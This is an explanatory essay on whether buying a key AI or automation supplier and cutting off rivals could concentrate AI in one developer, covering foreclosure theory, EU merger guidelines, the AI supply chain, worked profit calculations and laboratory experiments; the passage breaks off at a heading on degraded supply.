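# Buying a key automation or AI supplier and withholding it from rivals: could this concentrate AI in one developer?

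## What it means to buy a supplier and cut off competitors

Competing companies often depend on the same supplier for machines, parts, software or computing power. When one of them buys that supplier, it gains control over what the others can get, and sometimes it stops selling to them, as Amazon did after buying the warehouse-robot maker Kiva in 2012 and Tesla did after buying the factory-automation firm Grohmann in 2016. Economists and competition lawyers call this foreclosure. They developed the theory by studying older industries, but the question has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where the leading companies buy from, sell to and compete with one another.

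### The vocabulary

An upstream firm sells an input, and a downstream firm uses that input to make what it sells. A firm can be both. A cloud-computing company, for example, is downstream of the firm that designs its chips and upstream of the AI developer that rents its servers. In a vertical acquisition, a firm buys one of its suppliers or customers, as when a carmaker buys the company that builds its assembly lines. Unlike a horizontal acquisition, in which a firm buys a direct competitor, a vertical acquisition leaves the number of competitors unchanged. Any harm comes later, from how the new owner treats the other firms that need the supplier.

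Input foreclosure means denying rivals an input, or selling it to them on worse terms. It is total if supply stops and partial if price, quality or timing worsens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), which Commission staff published as a draft in April, list many partial forms: higher prices, lower quality, withheld information, late product releases, poorer service after the sale. The staff also count a subtler case, in which the merged firm improves the product for its own division and keeps the improvement from rivals who could reasonably have expected it. An AI developer that owned a coding tool could do this by giving the tool its newest model months before any competing tool got it. Nobody's service would get worse, yet the competing tools would fall behind. (The Commission adopted the final guidelines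 on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), and will apply them to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027.)

Customer foreclosure is the reverse case, in which a supplier buys an important customer or sales channel and rival suppliers lose access to buyers. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool in August 2026. Programmers had also used other developers' models through Cursor, where SpaceX could now favour Grok.

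Some mergers join firms that never traded with each other. In what the European Commission's staff call a diagonal merger, one firm controls a product used mainly by the other firm's competitors. The staff consider these deals especially damaging when the merged firm then restricts those competitors' access to the product (foreclosure), because a buyer that never used the product can hardly claim the savings that usually come from merging with one's own supplier.

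Entrenchment is a lead that rivals and new entrants cannot erode within the time that matters. In merger law the word has a narrower meaning, in which a dominant firm raises the barriers to entering its main market by gaining control of an asset that is important for competing there. Foreclosure does not entrench a firm if its rivals recover, and a firm can become entrenched without withholding anything from rivals.

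### Three routes to withholding

Buying the supplier is the most complete way to cut off competitors, because the owner decides whom the supplier serves, what it develops next and when a new version ships. Existing contracts slow the owner down, but Commission staff put little weight on them because they expire and firms can renegotiate them. Few supply contracts would meet the conditions the staff would want before relying on one. The terms would have to cover every practical way of foreclosing rivals, the customer would have to be able to spot a breach, and a court would have to be able to verify the breach and remedy it in time.

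A company can get much of the same result without buying the supplier, by taking an exclusive licence or hiring the supplier's staff. Under an exclusive licence, the supplier stays independent but agrees to serve only one customer, so rivals lose access for as long as the agreement runs. A company can also buy one supplier and sign exclusive contracts with the others, which leaves rivals without alternatives.

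Hiring a supplier's staff cuts off rivals more slowly than buying the company. The supplier keeps its name and may go on selling its old product, but the people who would have built the next version now work for one of its customers. Microsoft made a similar deal in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the model developer Inflection AI and licensed its models without taking over the company. Inflection was a small competitor, not a supplier that other developers relied on, so the deal cut off hardly anyone. If a firm did the same to the maker of a tool that a whole industry used, its rivals would be left with an ageing product and nobody to maintain it.

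An existing supplier can also cut off competitors without any purchase, by refusing to sell to them. The law usually permits this. In the EU, a refusal can be unlawful only if the firm is dominant, and even then the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set a strict test where the firm developed the input solely for its own use. The input must be indispensable to the firm that asks for it, with no real or potential substitute, and the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from that firm. Even a worse substitute normally defeats the complaint. The Commission reasons that a duty to share limits freedom of contract and property rights, and may weaken the incentive to develop such inputs.

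The bar for breaking the law is lower when a dominant firm already sells the input to others. If the firm disrupts supply to existing customers who compete with it downstream and whose orders are ordinary, it may break the law even if they could have managed without the input. A dominant firm that never opened its technology to outsiders therefore has more freedom to refuse supply than one that bought a supplier with many customers and then stopped serving them.

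OpenAI nearly stopped supplying a competitor in 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would wind down the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies. OpenAI also sells coding tools, so a cutoff would have hurt a competitor whatever the motive, and outsiders cannot determine the motive from the cutoff alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported on 3 December that OpenAI had struck a new deal that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build.

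### The layers of the AI supply chain

*Antitrust & AI supply chains*, by the legal scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, describes a competitive AI industry as one with several rivals at every layer and no firm active at more than one layer. The industry in late 2026 meets neither condition.

Chips are at the top of the supply chain. Training and running large models requires specialised processors, and Nvidia is their main designer, with an estimated 80 percent of the market as of 2024. Demand exceeded supply that year. In a shortage, a chip designer can favour some developers over others by choosing whom to serve first, without refusing anyone. Nvidia's hardware also depends on its proprietary software, CUDA, so switching to another company's chips also means reworking software. Arm, which licenses designs for central processors, is another important supplier at this layer.

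Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. The leaders are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which in 2021 had 39, 21 and 7 percent of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. All three also develop AI or invest in firms that do. Microsoft had reportedly put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and Google and Amazon had put more than $2 billion and $4 billion into Anthropic. Some of this money returns to the investor when the developer pays for computing time. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) recounts the worry of Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through price, bundling or better access to computing power, which would be partial foreclosure in the terms used above.

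OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models. They mostly sell access through an interface, where the customer's software sends a prompt and receives an answer while the model stays with the developer. If the developer cuts off access, the customer has no copy of the model to keep using, unlike a customer that has downloaded an open model.

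Developer tools connect AI models to the people who build with them. Two of the main ones are Grok Build and Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share and download open models. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

The last layer is applications and agents. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that run on their own models. Independent agent makers often buy model access from these same companies, so they depend on their competitors for the most important part of their product.

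Google works at every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and the other large companies work at several. The European Commission's staff accept that foreclosure can skip layers, so that a firm with power upstream gains share several steps downstream. For example, a chip designer with a stake in an agent company could have a reason to undersupply the cloud providers that serve that company's rivals.

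### What would have to be true

Buying a supplier would concentrate AI in one developer only if five things happened, each depending on the ones before it.

1. **The buyer really withdraws supply.** An owner may well prefer to keep selling, since it gains from a cutoff only if the profit on customers it wins exceeds the profit on the sales it gives up. Announcements are weak evidence, as OpenAI's reversal over Cursor showed. A threat can do some of the work all the same. Commission staff consider that fear of a cutoff may be enough to discourage rivals from entering or investing, even if no cutoff follows.

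2. **Rivals lack a substitute.** They may find another supplier, redesign their process so as to need less of the input, or sponsor a new entrant. The purchase can even help them, because a buyer that switches to its own supplier frees capacity at the independent ones. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's own AI unit, when OpenAI announced its cutoff, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. The economic test here is milder than the legal one. A poorer substitute normally defeats a claim that an input is indispensable, but it can still cost a rival customers.

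3. **The gap lasts.** If a rival needs six months to replace a tool, it loses roughly six months, and whether that is much depends on the industry. In AI the point cuts both ways. Models date quickly, so any single withheld model loses its value as an advantage, but the distance between leading developers and their followers is itself often a matter of months.

4. **The gap turns into market share.** Customers have to notice the difference, leave the weakened rival and then choose the firm that withheld the input over everyone else. With five competitors, of whom one loses a tool, the three bystanders may collect most of the customers who leave. The input need not be expensive for this to happen. A cheap component can matter a great deal if it is what sets the rival's product apart.

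5. **In AI, the share or the lead feeds on itself until one developer is out of reach.** Stucke and Ezrachi describe one such loop: the more software companies build on a model, the more data flows back to its developer, which improves the model and attracts more companies. Scale is another possible loop, and so is the use of a developer's best models to speed up its own research. Commission staff add that a firm in a race to innovate may cut off competitors before it has any sales downstream to protect, simply to arrive first.

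The length of this chain is itself a reason for caution. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence would happen about a third of the time, and 80 percent is generous for some of the steps. But a rich developer can make more than one attempt by buying more than one supplier.

No single kind of evidence covers all five steps. Laboratory experiments can show whether people in the position of an integrated firm choose to withhold when the payoffs are known, though they simulate years in an afternoon. Case histories such as Kiva's can show that supply stopped, what the rivals did next and how long they took, but not what would have happened without the purchase. Statistical studies of many vertical mergers can estimate the average effect on prices, costs and market share, but that average may hide a few harmful deals among many harmless ones.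 Studies of firms with unequal access to automation offer evidence on whether a technological lead brings more sales. Merger investigators can read internal documents and measure margins and customer switching, so they are the best informed about motive and substitutes, but they usually have to predict the merged firm's conduct. The AI deals of 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence on withdrawal and substitutes in AI, but they are too recent to reveal much about lasting market shares. The argument about a self-reinforcing lead has to rest on theory and on how quickly followers have caught up so far, because there is no completed case to study.

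## Theory: when withholding an input pays

A firm that buys a supplier and turns away the supplier's other customers gives up the profit on those sales. For much of the late twentieth century, many American economists and lawyers doubted that a sensible owner would ever do this to gain market power. Modern foreclosure theory grew out of attempts to find out when their reasoning holds.

### One monopoly profit

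Suppose customers will pay at most 100 for a finished product. Several equally good manufacturers can turn an input into that product at a cost of 20, and only one firm makes the input. Competition keeps the manufacturers from earning anything beyond their costs, so the input maker can charge them 80. If it buys one manufacturer and stops supplying the others, it sells the product for 100, spends 20 on manufacturing and keeps 80, as before. It would lose money from the cutoff if one of the excluded manufacturers could have done the work for 15, because it could have charged that firm 85.

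Economists call this the single monopoly profit argument. Posner (1979), in *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, credits the underlying idea to Aaron Director's work at the University of Chicago in the 1950s. A product and its distribution are complements, so a higher price for one reduces what buyers will pay for the other. Posner concluded that a monopolist that takes over its distributors must be seeking efficiency. The legal scholar Robert Bork went further and, according to *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement*, regarded foreclosure itself as an illusion, a neutral rearrangement of who buys from whom.

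The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on several assumptions. The monopoly must be secure. Each unit of the product must need a fixed amount of the input, or manufacturers would respond to the price of 80 by using less of it. The supplier must be free to set its price and able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. *A Simple Model of Anticompetitive Vertical Integration* reduces the benchmark to three assumptions: an upstream monopolist, identical products downstream and contracts that everyone can observe. It finds that the result fails if any of them is missing.

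The simplest case in which withholding is profitable is when a regulator caps the input's price. Suppose the cap is 50 and competition among manufacturers brings the product's price down to 70. If the input maker buys one manufacturer and refuses to supply the rest, it can charge 100 for the product and collect the 30 it could not get under the cap. The input maker could have the same motive after a long contract at a low price expires, if it expected trouble in raising the price openly.

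### A supplier that cannot limit its own sales

Hart and Tirole (1990) questioned whether even an unregulated monopolist can collect the full 80. The same problem arises in franchising. A restaurant franchisee wants to know that the chain will not open another branch next door, but once the franchisee has paid, the chain gains by selling a second franchise. If franchisees expect this, they pay less from the start. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, show that the problem is general.

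Suppose the price of a product equals 130 minus the number of units sold, the input costs 10 a unit to make, and manufacturing adds no other cost. The most profitable plan is to sell 60 units at 70, for a profit of 3,600. With two manufacturers, the supplier would sell 30 units of the input to each and charge each 2,100, its entire revenue from selling 30 units at 70.

Suppose that the second manufacturer has signed and the supplier talks privately to the first. If the supplier sells the first manufacturer 45 units instead of 30, total sales rise to 75 and the price drops to 55. The supplier and the first manufacturer together earn 2,025 on those 45 units, compared with 1,800 on 30, so both can come out ahead. The second manufacturer paid 2,100 for units that now bring in only 1,650. It would foresee this and refuse to pay 2,100. In equilibrium the supplier sells 40 units to each manufacturer,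 the price is 50 and the supplier's profit is 3,200. More competition among its customers lowers that profit, which would be only 2,000 with five manufacturers.

Merging with one manufacturer solves the supplier's problem, because any extra sale to the other manufacturer now lowers the merged firm's own profit. The merged firm sells 60 units itself, supplies nobody else and earns 3,600, while consumers pay 70 instead of 50. The Chicago school was right that there is only one monopoly profit to earn, but the supplier may need the merger to earn it. For Rey and Tirole, this kind of foreclosure restores monopoly power rather than extending it.

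A substitute can make supplying the rival more profitable than cutting it off, and it reduces the harm to consumers. Suppose that the excluded manufacturer could buy an equivalent input elsewhere for 25. The merged firm does best to supply its rival at 25, since the rival would otherwise buy the same quantity from someone else. The rival takes 30 units, the merged firm sells 45 of its own, and the price settles at 55. Consumers are still worse off than before the merger, but the price rises by 5 instead of 20. If the merged firm cut its rival off completely, it would only lose the 15 it earns on each unit it sells to the rival. In this theory, an owner stops supply entirely only when the rival has nowhere else to go, or when the alternative is so expensive that the rival could not sell anything made with it.

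The theory depends on what manufacturers believe about contracts they cannot see. If each one assumes that the other has received the same offer, the supplier has nothing to gain from a secret deal and earns 3,600 without merging. An exclusive contract with one manufacturer can also have the same effect as the merger, so a ban on the merger alone might change little. A rule that the supplier must treat all customers equally can raise the price by making secret discounts impossible. In the example, the price goes back up to 70.

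*Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) adds that if several equally good suppliers compete on price, none has a monopoly to restore. Buying one could still hurt rivals, but for a different reason.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit when its competitors' costs rise, even if its own products and costs don't improve. A competitor with higher costs produces less and charges more, as Normann explains, and the other firms in the market can increase both their shares and their prices. Steven Salop and David Scheffman developed this into a theory of exclusion in papers published in 1983 and 1987. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable from the first day, even if the competitor stays in business, whereas in a price war the aggressor loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later.

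Owning a supplier helps because the owner is protected from the scarcity it creates. In one version, the owner buys more of a scarce input than it needs, which raises the market price. Its rivals pay that price for everything they use, while the owner draws on its own supply. Thomas Krattenmaker and Salop turned the idea into a legal test in 1986. Under it, a court would ask whether the conduct significantly raised competitors' costs, and then whether this gave the firm power over the price of its own product. The second condition excludes many cases. A firm that injures one of its six competitors may gain a few customers, but the other five still keep it from raising its price.

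Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, worked out how a merger could have this effect even where suppliers start with no market power. Two suppliers make the same input at a cost of, say, 10, and sell it to two manufacturers. Competition between the suppliers keeps the price at 10. One manufacturer then buys one of the suppliers, which stops competing for the other manufacturer's orders. The remaining supplier can now charge that manufacturer more, and raises its price to 20. The independent manufacturer has to charge more for its product, so the merged firm gains customers and can raise its own price as well.

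If the input became very expensive, the independent manufacturer could merge with the remaining supplier and get it at cost again. The merged firm therefore does better to keep offering the input at a price that hurts its rival but doesn't make that second merger worthwhile.

Reiffen (1992), a published comment on the model, objected that the merged firm would like everyone to believe it will not sell the input, but would want to sell once the remaining supplier raised its price. Hart and Tirole had made the same objection. If the remaining supplier charged 20, the merged firm could offer the input at 19, earning 9 on every unit while barely helping its rival. The other supplier would respond with 18, and so on until the price was back to 10. Ordover and colleagues replied that the merged firm would foresee this price war. If suppliers bid openly against each other, every cut by the merged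 firm would lead to another by the other supplier, and the only lasting result would be a cheaper input for the merged firm's rival. The merged firm would therefore stop bidding while the price was still above cost.

Choi and Yi (1996) found the reply unsatisfactory in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment* because the independent manufacturer can choose how to run the auction. If it asks for sealed bids, the merged firm can no longer count on its competitor to see and respond to each price cut, and the price falls back to 10.

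The objection seems to me too simple for many real markets, where a firm has ways to make a refusal credible. It can redesign the input so that it no longer works with a rival's equipment, or refuse consistently until it has a reputation for refusing. Products may also differ enough that a small price cut wins few orders, which weakens the incentive to resume sales. Riordan describes how rivals' costs can rise without any refusal. Customers may stop buying from a supplier that their competitor owns because they fear worse quality or service, and the other suppliers can then charge more. Choi and Yi themselves proposed another mechanism. A merged firm may invest less in cutting the cost of making its input, because lower costs would tempt it to sell to its rival at a lower price. The rival then pays more for the input, even though the merged firm has not committed to anything.

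Rey and Tirole point out that the result depends on suppliers charging a simple price per unit. If the remaining supplier could charge a fixed fee and sell each unit at cost, the fee would take the manufacturer's profit without raising the price of its product, unless the fee drove the manufacturer out of the market. Schutz (2010) found that even when several integrated firms sell an identical input to outsiders, its price can stay above the cost of making it, especially where competition for final customers is fierce. A firm that supplies an outsider loses an input sale whenever it takes one of the outsider's customers, so it competes less hard for them. The other integrated firms may therefore prefer to let it keep supplying the outsider rather than undercut its price.

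### Blocking a future competitor

The Chicago argument also depends on the supplier's monopoly lasting. In a 2002 model by Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman, that monopoly may not last, because a newcomer with a better finished product could later learn to make the input. If the monopolist sells the newcomer the input now, the newcomer earns money, survives and eventually stops needing the monopolist. If the monopolist refuses, the newcomer may never earn enough to justify entering either market.

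Suppose that supplying the newcomer would bring the monopolist 10 a year for three years, after which the newcomer would have an even chance of producing its own input and taking away 100 of the monopolist's profit. Refusing costs 30 and avoids an expected loss of 50, so refusing is profitable overall even though it lowers the monopolist's profit in each of the three years. Fumagalli and Motta (2018), in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure*, reach a similar conclusion about an incumbent that gives up income now to deprive a rival of the early profits it needs to succeed.

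This motive is stronger when customers could become suppliers, but the refusal has to come before the newcomer has other sources of money. A rich competitor that can finance its own research through several lean years will probably enter anyway, so the monopolist would lose the 30 for nothing.

### Vertical arithmetic

*The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) argues that the models now cover so many cases that a lawyer can usually find one to support a preferred conclusion. It criticizes the literature for mostly proving that harm can happen and seldom discussing when it is likely. Competition agencies need something they can estimate for a particular merger. One tool is a short calculation called vertical arithmetic.

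Take a supplier that sells rivals 100 units of an input, each of which goes into one unit of their product. Four quantities matter:

- m_u is the profit that the merged firm gives up on each unit of input it no longer sells.
- L is the share of their sales that the rivals lose when supply stops.
- D, the diversion, is the share of those lost sales that move to the merged firm.
- m_d is the profit that the merged firm makes on each sale it gains.

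Stopping supply costs the merged firm 100 × m_u. Its rivals lose 100 × L sales, of which 100 × L × D come to the merged firm, and each is worth m_d. After dividing both sides by 100, withholding pays when

L × D × m_d > m_u.

Let D be 0.4, m_d be 40 and m_u be 10. If the rivals lose 80 percent of their sales, the merged firm gains 0.8 × 0.4 × 40, or 12.8, for every 10 it gives up, and withholding pays. If they lose half, it gains 8 and should keep selling. It breaks even if they lose 62.5 percent.

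The margin m_d must include what the merged firm earns on the extra sale from making both the input and the product. Pittman, an economist at the US Justice Department, separates the two in his introduction *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust Analysis*. He imagines a steelmaker that buys its iron ore supplier and then refuses to sell ore to another steelmaker, which loses all its sales. If the margin is M1 on ore and M2 on steel, the refusal is profitable when diversion exceeds M1/(M1 + M2). In the example above, M1 is 10 and M2 is 30, so diversion would have to exceed a quarter.

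Market shares give a first guess at diversion. If the merged steelmaker has 50 percent of the market and the competitor it cuts off has 20, the merged firm might expect to win 50/80, or 62.5 percent, of that competitor's customers. An investigator would lower that figure if the merged firm's mills were already full, if other steelmakers had spare capacity or if some customers would stop buying steel. In a market of five equal firms, the first guess is 20/80, or 25 percent, which is exactly the break-even rate. Cutting off one competitor there would at best break even, and only if that competitor lost all its customers and none of them left the market. Cutting off all four competitors at once would raise diversion, because customers would have fewer alternatives.

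Substitutes matter because they lower L. If the rivals can switch to an input that costs slightly more and works slightly worse, and lose 20 percent of their customers as a result, the merged firm gains 3.2 for each 10 it gives up. L also depends on the kind of input. A manufacturer cut off from a machine supplier still has the machines it bought earlier, so L starts close to zero and grows only as the manufacturer needs to add or replace machines. A software company that rents access to a model can lose that access overnight, and L then depends on how quickly the company can switch to another model.

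The calculation is easy to misuse because its quantities depend on one another. Withholding looks most attractive when m_u is small, but *Vertical mergers without foreclosure* (Kadner‐Graziano, 2024) shows that a supplier free to set its price to one of several competing customers earns more per unit than that customer does. In Pittman's terms, M1 is then larger than M2, and withholding from that customer is profitable only if diversion is above one half. So if a supplier earns 10 per unit while its customers earn 30, something must be holding its price down. If that is a competing supplier, rivals can buy elsewhere and L is probably low. An investigator who combines a low input margin with a high L may therefore be describing a market that cannot exist. The combination is more believable where something else keeps the margin down, such as an old contract or a young supplier's decision to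 sell cheaply while it wins customers.

The calculation can also understate the danger, and I would give this more weight. It covers only a complete cutoff, but the merged firm could instead charge rivals more. *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) traces this incentive to the sales that the firm's own downstream division recaptures when its rivals have to pay more. In the earlier case where L is 0.5, stopping supply would cost the merged firm 10 a unit and bring in 8, so it would keep supplying. But a breakdown in negotiations would now cost it only 2 a unit, compared with 10 for the supplier before the merger. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the input price rises by half the difference, or 4. Rivals therefore pay more even though cutting them off would be unprofitable. The calculation also leaves out the higher price that the merged firm may be able to charge its existing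 customers once its rivals are weaker.

### What the merger saves

The same merger may lower prices. In the earlier example, the price is 130 minus the number of units sold and the input costs 10. If that market has one manufacturer and one supplier, which charges a simple price per unit, the supplier's most profitable price is 70. The manufacturer adds its own markup and sells 30 units at 100, so the supplier earns 1,800 and the manufacturer 900. If they merge, they set the final price using the input's actual cost of 10, and sell 60 units at 70 for a profit of 3,600. Consumers pay 30 less per unit, and the firms earn 900 more between them. The two successive markups are called double marginalisation, and eliminating one of them has been the standard economic defence of vertical mergers since Joseph Spengler described the effect in 1950.

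Savings count in a merger's favor only if a contract could not have produced them. Here, if the supplier charged 10 a unit plus a fixed fee, the manufacturer would choose to sell 60 units, and the price would again be 70. Firms use such contracts, but they do not always work. A supplier that does not know how much its customer can earn will struggle to set the fee, and usually keeps some markup on each unit. Riordan attributes the gain from merging to the two divisions then sharing this information.

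For a machine that a factory buys once, the gain is smaller than the textbook example suggests. Removing the machine maker's markup lowers the cost of equipping the factory but not the cost of producing each additional unit, so the owner has little immediate reason to cut the price of its product. For software or computing power that a firm pays for by use, the effect on price could be considerable.

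Better coordination and investment may matter more for automation. A machine maker that designs equipment for one customer's factory risks what economists call hold-up: the customer can demand a lower price once the design is finished and useless to anyone else. If the customer owns the machine maker, that risk disappears, and the two can develop equipment that neither would have paid for separately. But other customers may become more cautious. A firm that expects its competitor's subsidiary to raise prices or delay orders has less reason to build its plants around that subsidiary's machines.

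A single merger can both remove a markup and raise rivals' costs. Michael Salinger's 1988 model includes both effects, and the final price can rise or fall. Harm to a competitor is hard to interpret because it can lose sales whether it has to pay more for the input or the merged firm has become cheaper and better. For this reason, Rey and Tirole warn against treating a fall in a competitor's share price as evidence of foreclosure.

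### What static models leave out

Most of these calculations cover a single period with a fixed set of suppliers and products. A cutoff lasts longer, and L changes as rivals adjust. In the earlier example, rivals lose 80 percent of their sales in the first year, and the merged firm gains 2.8 more than it sacrifices on each unit. Suppose the rivals find a new supplier and are down by only 20 percent in the second year. The merged firm then gains 3.2 a unit but still forgoes 10, because the rivals it cut off have no reason to come back. It loses 6.8 a unit in that year and in every later year like it. But if the end customers who switched never return, L stays at 0.8 and the cutoff remains profitable after the rivals have replaced the input. Profitability can therefore depend on whether end customers return, which a first-year calculation would miss.

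Withholding an input can backfire if it draws in a new supplier. Several large buyers who have just lost the same supplier will pay for a replacement, which makes them an attractive market for a newcomer. The merged firm may then face a stronger independent supplier than the one it bought. However, fear of a cutoff may discourage new firms from entering downstream.

It is even harder to tell whether withholding helps or hurts innovation. In work by Richard Gilbert and Riordan, an integrated monopolist makes its input less compatible with other firms' products, which discourages rivals that might have innovated more efficiently. The same conduct can sometimes raise efficiency, because it gives the monopolist more reason to improve its own product. Withholding may also slow the supplier's progress, because it learns from only one customer after the cutoff instead of many. This loss is not included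 in m_u, and m_d does not include what a firm learns from each additional customer it wins. The second omission could be large for products that improve with use, as some AI products may.

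## Laboratory experiments on foreclosure

The theory leaves open how people behave in two situations. In the first, a supplier promises each customer that it will limit its sales to the others, but no customer can check. In the second, the owner of a supplier wants to stay out of the market for an input, but a small price cut would win it an order today. Real companies negotiate such matters in private, so economists have studied them in laboratory experiments. Each participant plays a supplier or one of its customers, learns what the possible choices would earn, and earns cash based on profit. In some groups the supplier and the customer are separate firms, while in others one participant earns the profits of both, as an owner would after a merger. The rest of the game stays the same, so a difference in behaviour suggests that the merger caused it.

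### One producer and two retailers

*Vertical Foreclosure in Experimental Markets* (Martin, Normann and Snyder, 2001) tested Hart and Tirole's argument that a monopolist selling to competing customers cannot limit its own sales. One participant plays the only producer of a good, and two others play retailers. The producer offers each retailer a number of units for a fixed total payment, and each retailer accepts or refuses. The three players' combined earnings are highest, at 100, if two units reach the market. If contracts are secret, the producer is tempted to sell extra units to one retailer, and the theory predicts that it will sell four units in total and that combined earnings will be 72.

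Participants oversold when contracts were secret. Producers offered 3.64 units on average, and the three players together earned about 68. When one participant ran both the producer and a retailer, sales and profits came close to the monopoly level. Public contracts, which let each retailer see the other's offer, had much the same effect without a merger. These results supported Hart and Tirole's claim, as well as Rey and Tirole's warning that banning the merger may change little if the supplier can bind itself in another way. The overselling also looks robust, since producers offered 3.68 units for a joint profit of 68 when Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017) repeated the secret-contract version more than a decade later in *Communication in vertical markets*.

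The theory predicted the division of profit less accurately. In theory, a producer that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers leaves the retailers almost nothing. In the experiments, producers that had not merged collected only part of the profit, even when contracts were public. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. People often reject splits they find unfair, so proposers offer more. A merger let the producer take more from the remaining retailer. These results weaken the Chicago argument, which assumes that a monopolist can collect the whole monopoly profit through the price of its input without merging.

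The experiment also gives evidence of what customers believe about contracts they cannot see. A retailer who gets a surprisingly large offer may think that it alone got one, or that the other retailer got the same. Overselling is profitable for the producer only if retailers believe the first. Martin and colleagues inferred from the offers retailers refused that participants held a mixture of the two beliefs. Keeping the same three people together for all ten rounds, which might have let the producer earn a reputation for restraint, made no significant difference.

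Moellers and colleagues then tested whether communication could replace a merger. Their 285 participants played 15 rounds, and in some versions they could exchange typed messages for a minute or more before the producer made its offers. They could promise anything, but no promise was binding. The table gives the averages. The monopoly outcome would be 2 units and a joint profit of 100.

| Messages | Units offered | Joint profit | Producer's profit | Retailers' profit |
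|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 68.3 | 45.3 | 23.0 |
| Private, between the producer and each retailer | 2.98 | 82.5 | 51.1 | 31.4 |
| Private or open, as the sender chose | 2.55 | 87.4 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| Open to all three | 2.41 | 89.5 | 42.5 | 47.1 |

With open conversation, the market moved most of the way to monopoly, and the benefit to consumers fell by more than half. A merger may therefore add little harm in an industry that already has a forum for such conversation. But the retailers kept the gains, so a producer that wanted the monopoly profit for itself would still have a reason to buy one of them.

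Some participants tried to make exclusive deals for the industry's entire output. These deals ended in oversupply because nothing stopped the producer from also selling to the other retailer. An exclusive contract can replace a merger only if the customer can enforce it.

### Two competing suppliers

*Vertical Mergers, Foreclosure and Raising Rivals' Costs* (Normann, 2011) examines a disputed model by Ordover and colleagues, in which a merged firm stops supplying its rival so that the remaining supplier can charge the rival more. Two participants play suppliers who compete for the orders of one independent manufacturer. Each picks a price from 1 to 9, and the lower price wins. The winning supplier earns the most from the order, 99 pence, at a price of 6. In the merged version, one supplier also owns a competing manufacturer, which earns more when its rival pays more. It earns 66 pence if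 the winning price is 1 and 132 pence if it is 6.

If the merged supplier withdraws by charging 7 or more, the other supplier does best to charge 6, and the merged supplier earns 132 without selling anything to the rival. But the merged supplier could then charge 5, win the order and earn 195. The other supplier expects this and lowers its price, so perfectly rational players end up at a price of 1 with or without the merger. Reiffen, and Hart and Tirole, raised this objection to the model.

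The 140 participants did not behave as either side of the dispute expected. When partners changed every round, the average price was 1.81 without a merger and 2.83 with one. When partners stayed the same, it was 2.67 and 4.40. These prices are positions on a scale with uneven steps, so percentage changes mean little. Yet the merged suppliers rarely withdrew. With changing partners, they charged 7 or more in 29 of 300 choices, and one participant made 12 of those. The merged suppliers won the order outright 32 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the independent suppliers, and the rest were ties.

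Ordinary collusion explains some of the increase among fixed partners. If both suppliers charge 6 and split the order, the merged one earns 181.5, compared with 132 if it withdraws. Two of the five merged pairs colluded in this way for most of the session. This hurts the independent manufacturer as much as a withdrawal would, but a competition authority that looked only for refusals to supply would miss it.

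Normann explains the effect among changing partners by arguing that a merged supplier loses less when it charges too much. An independent supplier that overcharges earns nothing from that order, while a merged one still has the profit from its own manufacturer. The merged supplier therefore overcharges more often, which lets the other supplier charge more as well. If this is right, the effect might fade as players learn, and prices did fall over the 15 rounds. But when Normann ran extra sessions of 25 rounds, the average price in the last ten was still 2.51 with a merger and 1.46 without. The samples are small, with four sessions of ten people in each version for the main comparison among changing partners.

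Merged suppliers withdrew much more often when rivals could see their past prices. Möllers (2016), in *Reputation and Foreclosure with Vertical Integration*, gave 136 participants the same merged market, with a new partner each round and a 90 percent chance that the game would continue. In one version, the independent supplier could see every price that its current opponent had charged in earlier rounds, mostly to other people. Merged suppliers withdrew in 49 percent of their choices in that version, up from 18 percent when nobody could see the record. The average price that the independent manufacturer paid rose from 2.87 to 4.18.

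In the first round, 29 percent of the independent suppliers charged the monopoly price of 6. By the fourth, 77 percent of those who had seen only withdrawals did so. Even so, the full outcome that Ordover and colleagues described, with one supplier out of the market and the other charging the monopoly price, occurred in only 26 percent of cases with a visible record and 1 percent of cases without one.

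Möllers also let participants decide whether to reveal their record. Merged suppliers revealed it more often than independent ones, but more than half of merged suppliers kept it hidden in every stretch of the game. Those who revealed it withdrew about 60 percent of the time, and those who hid it less than 6 percent. The gap partly reflects who chose to reveal, since players who already planned to withdraw had the most to gain from showing their record. The version in which every merged supplier's record was automatically visible is better evidence that visibility itself affects withdrawal.

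These results weaken the objection that a merged firm can never make its refusal believable, at least where it deals with the same industry repeatedly. Real competitors seldom see all of another firm's past prices. But an outright refusal to sell is easier to notice than a high quote, so a firm that wanted a reputation for withholding could build one more easily by stopping sales.

### Degraded supply

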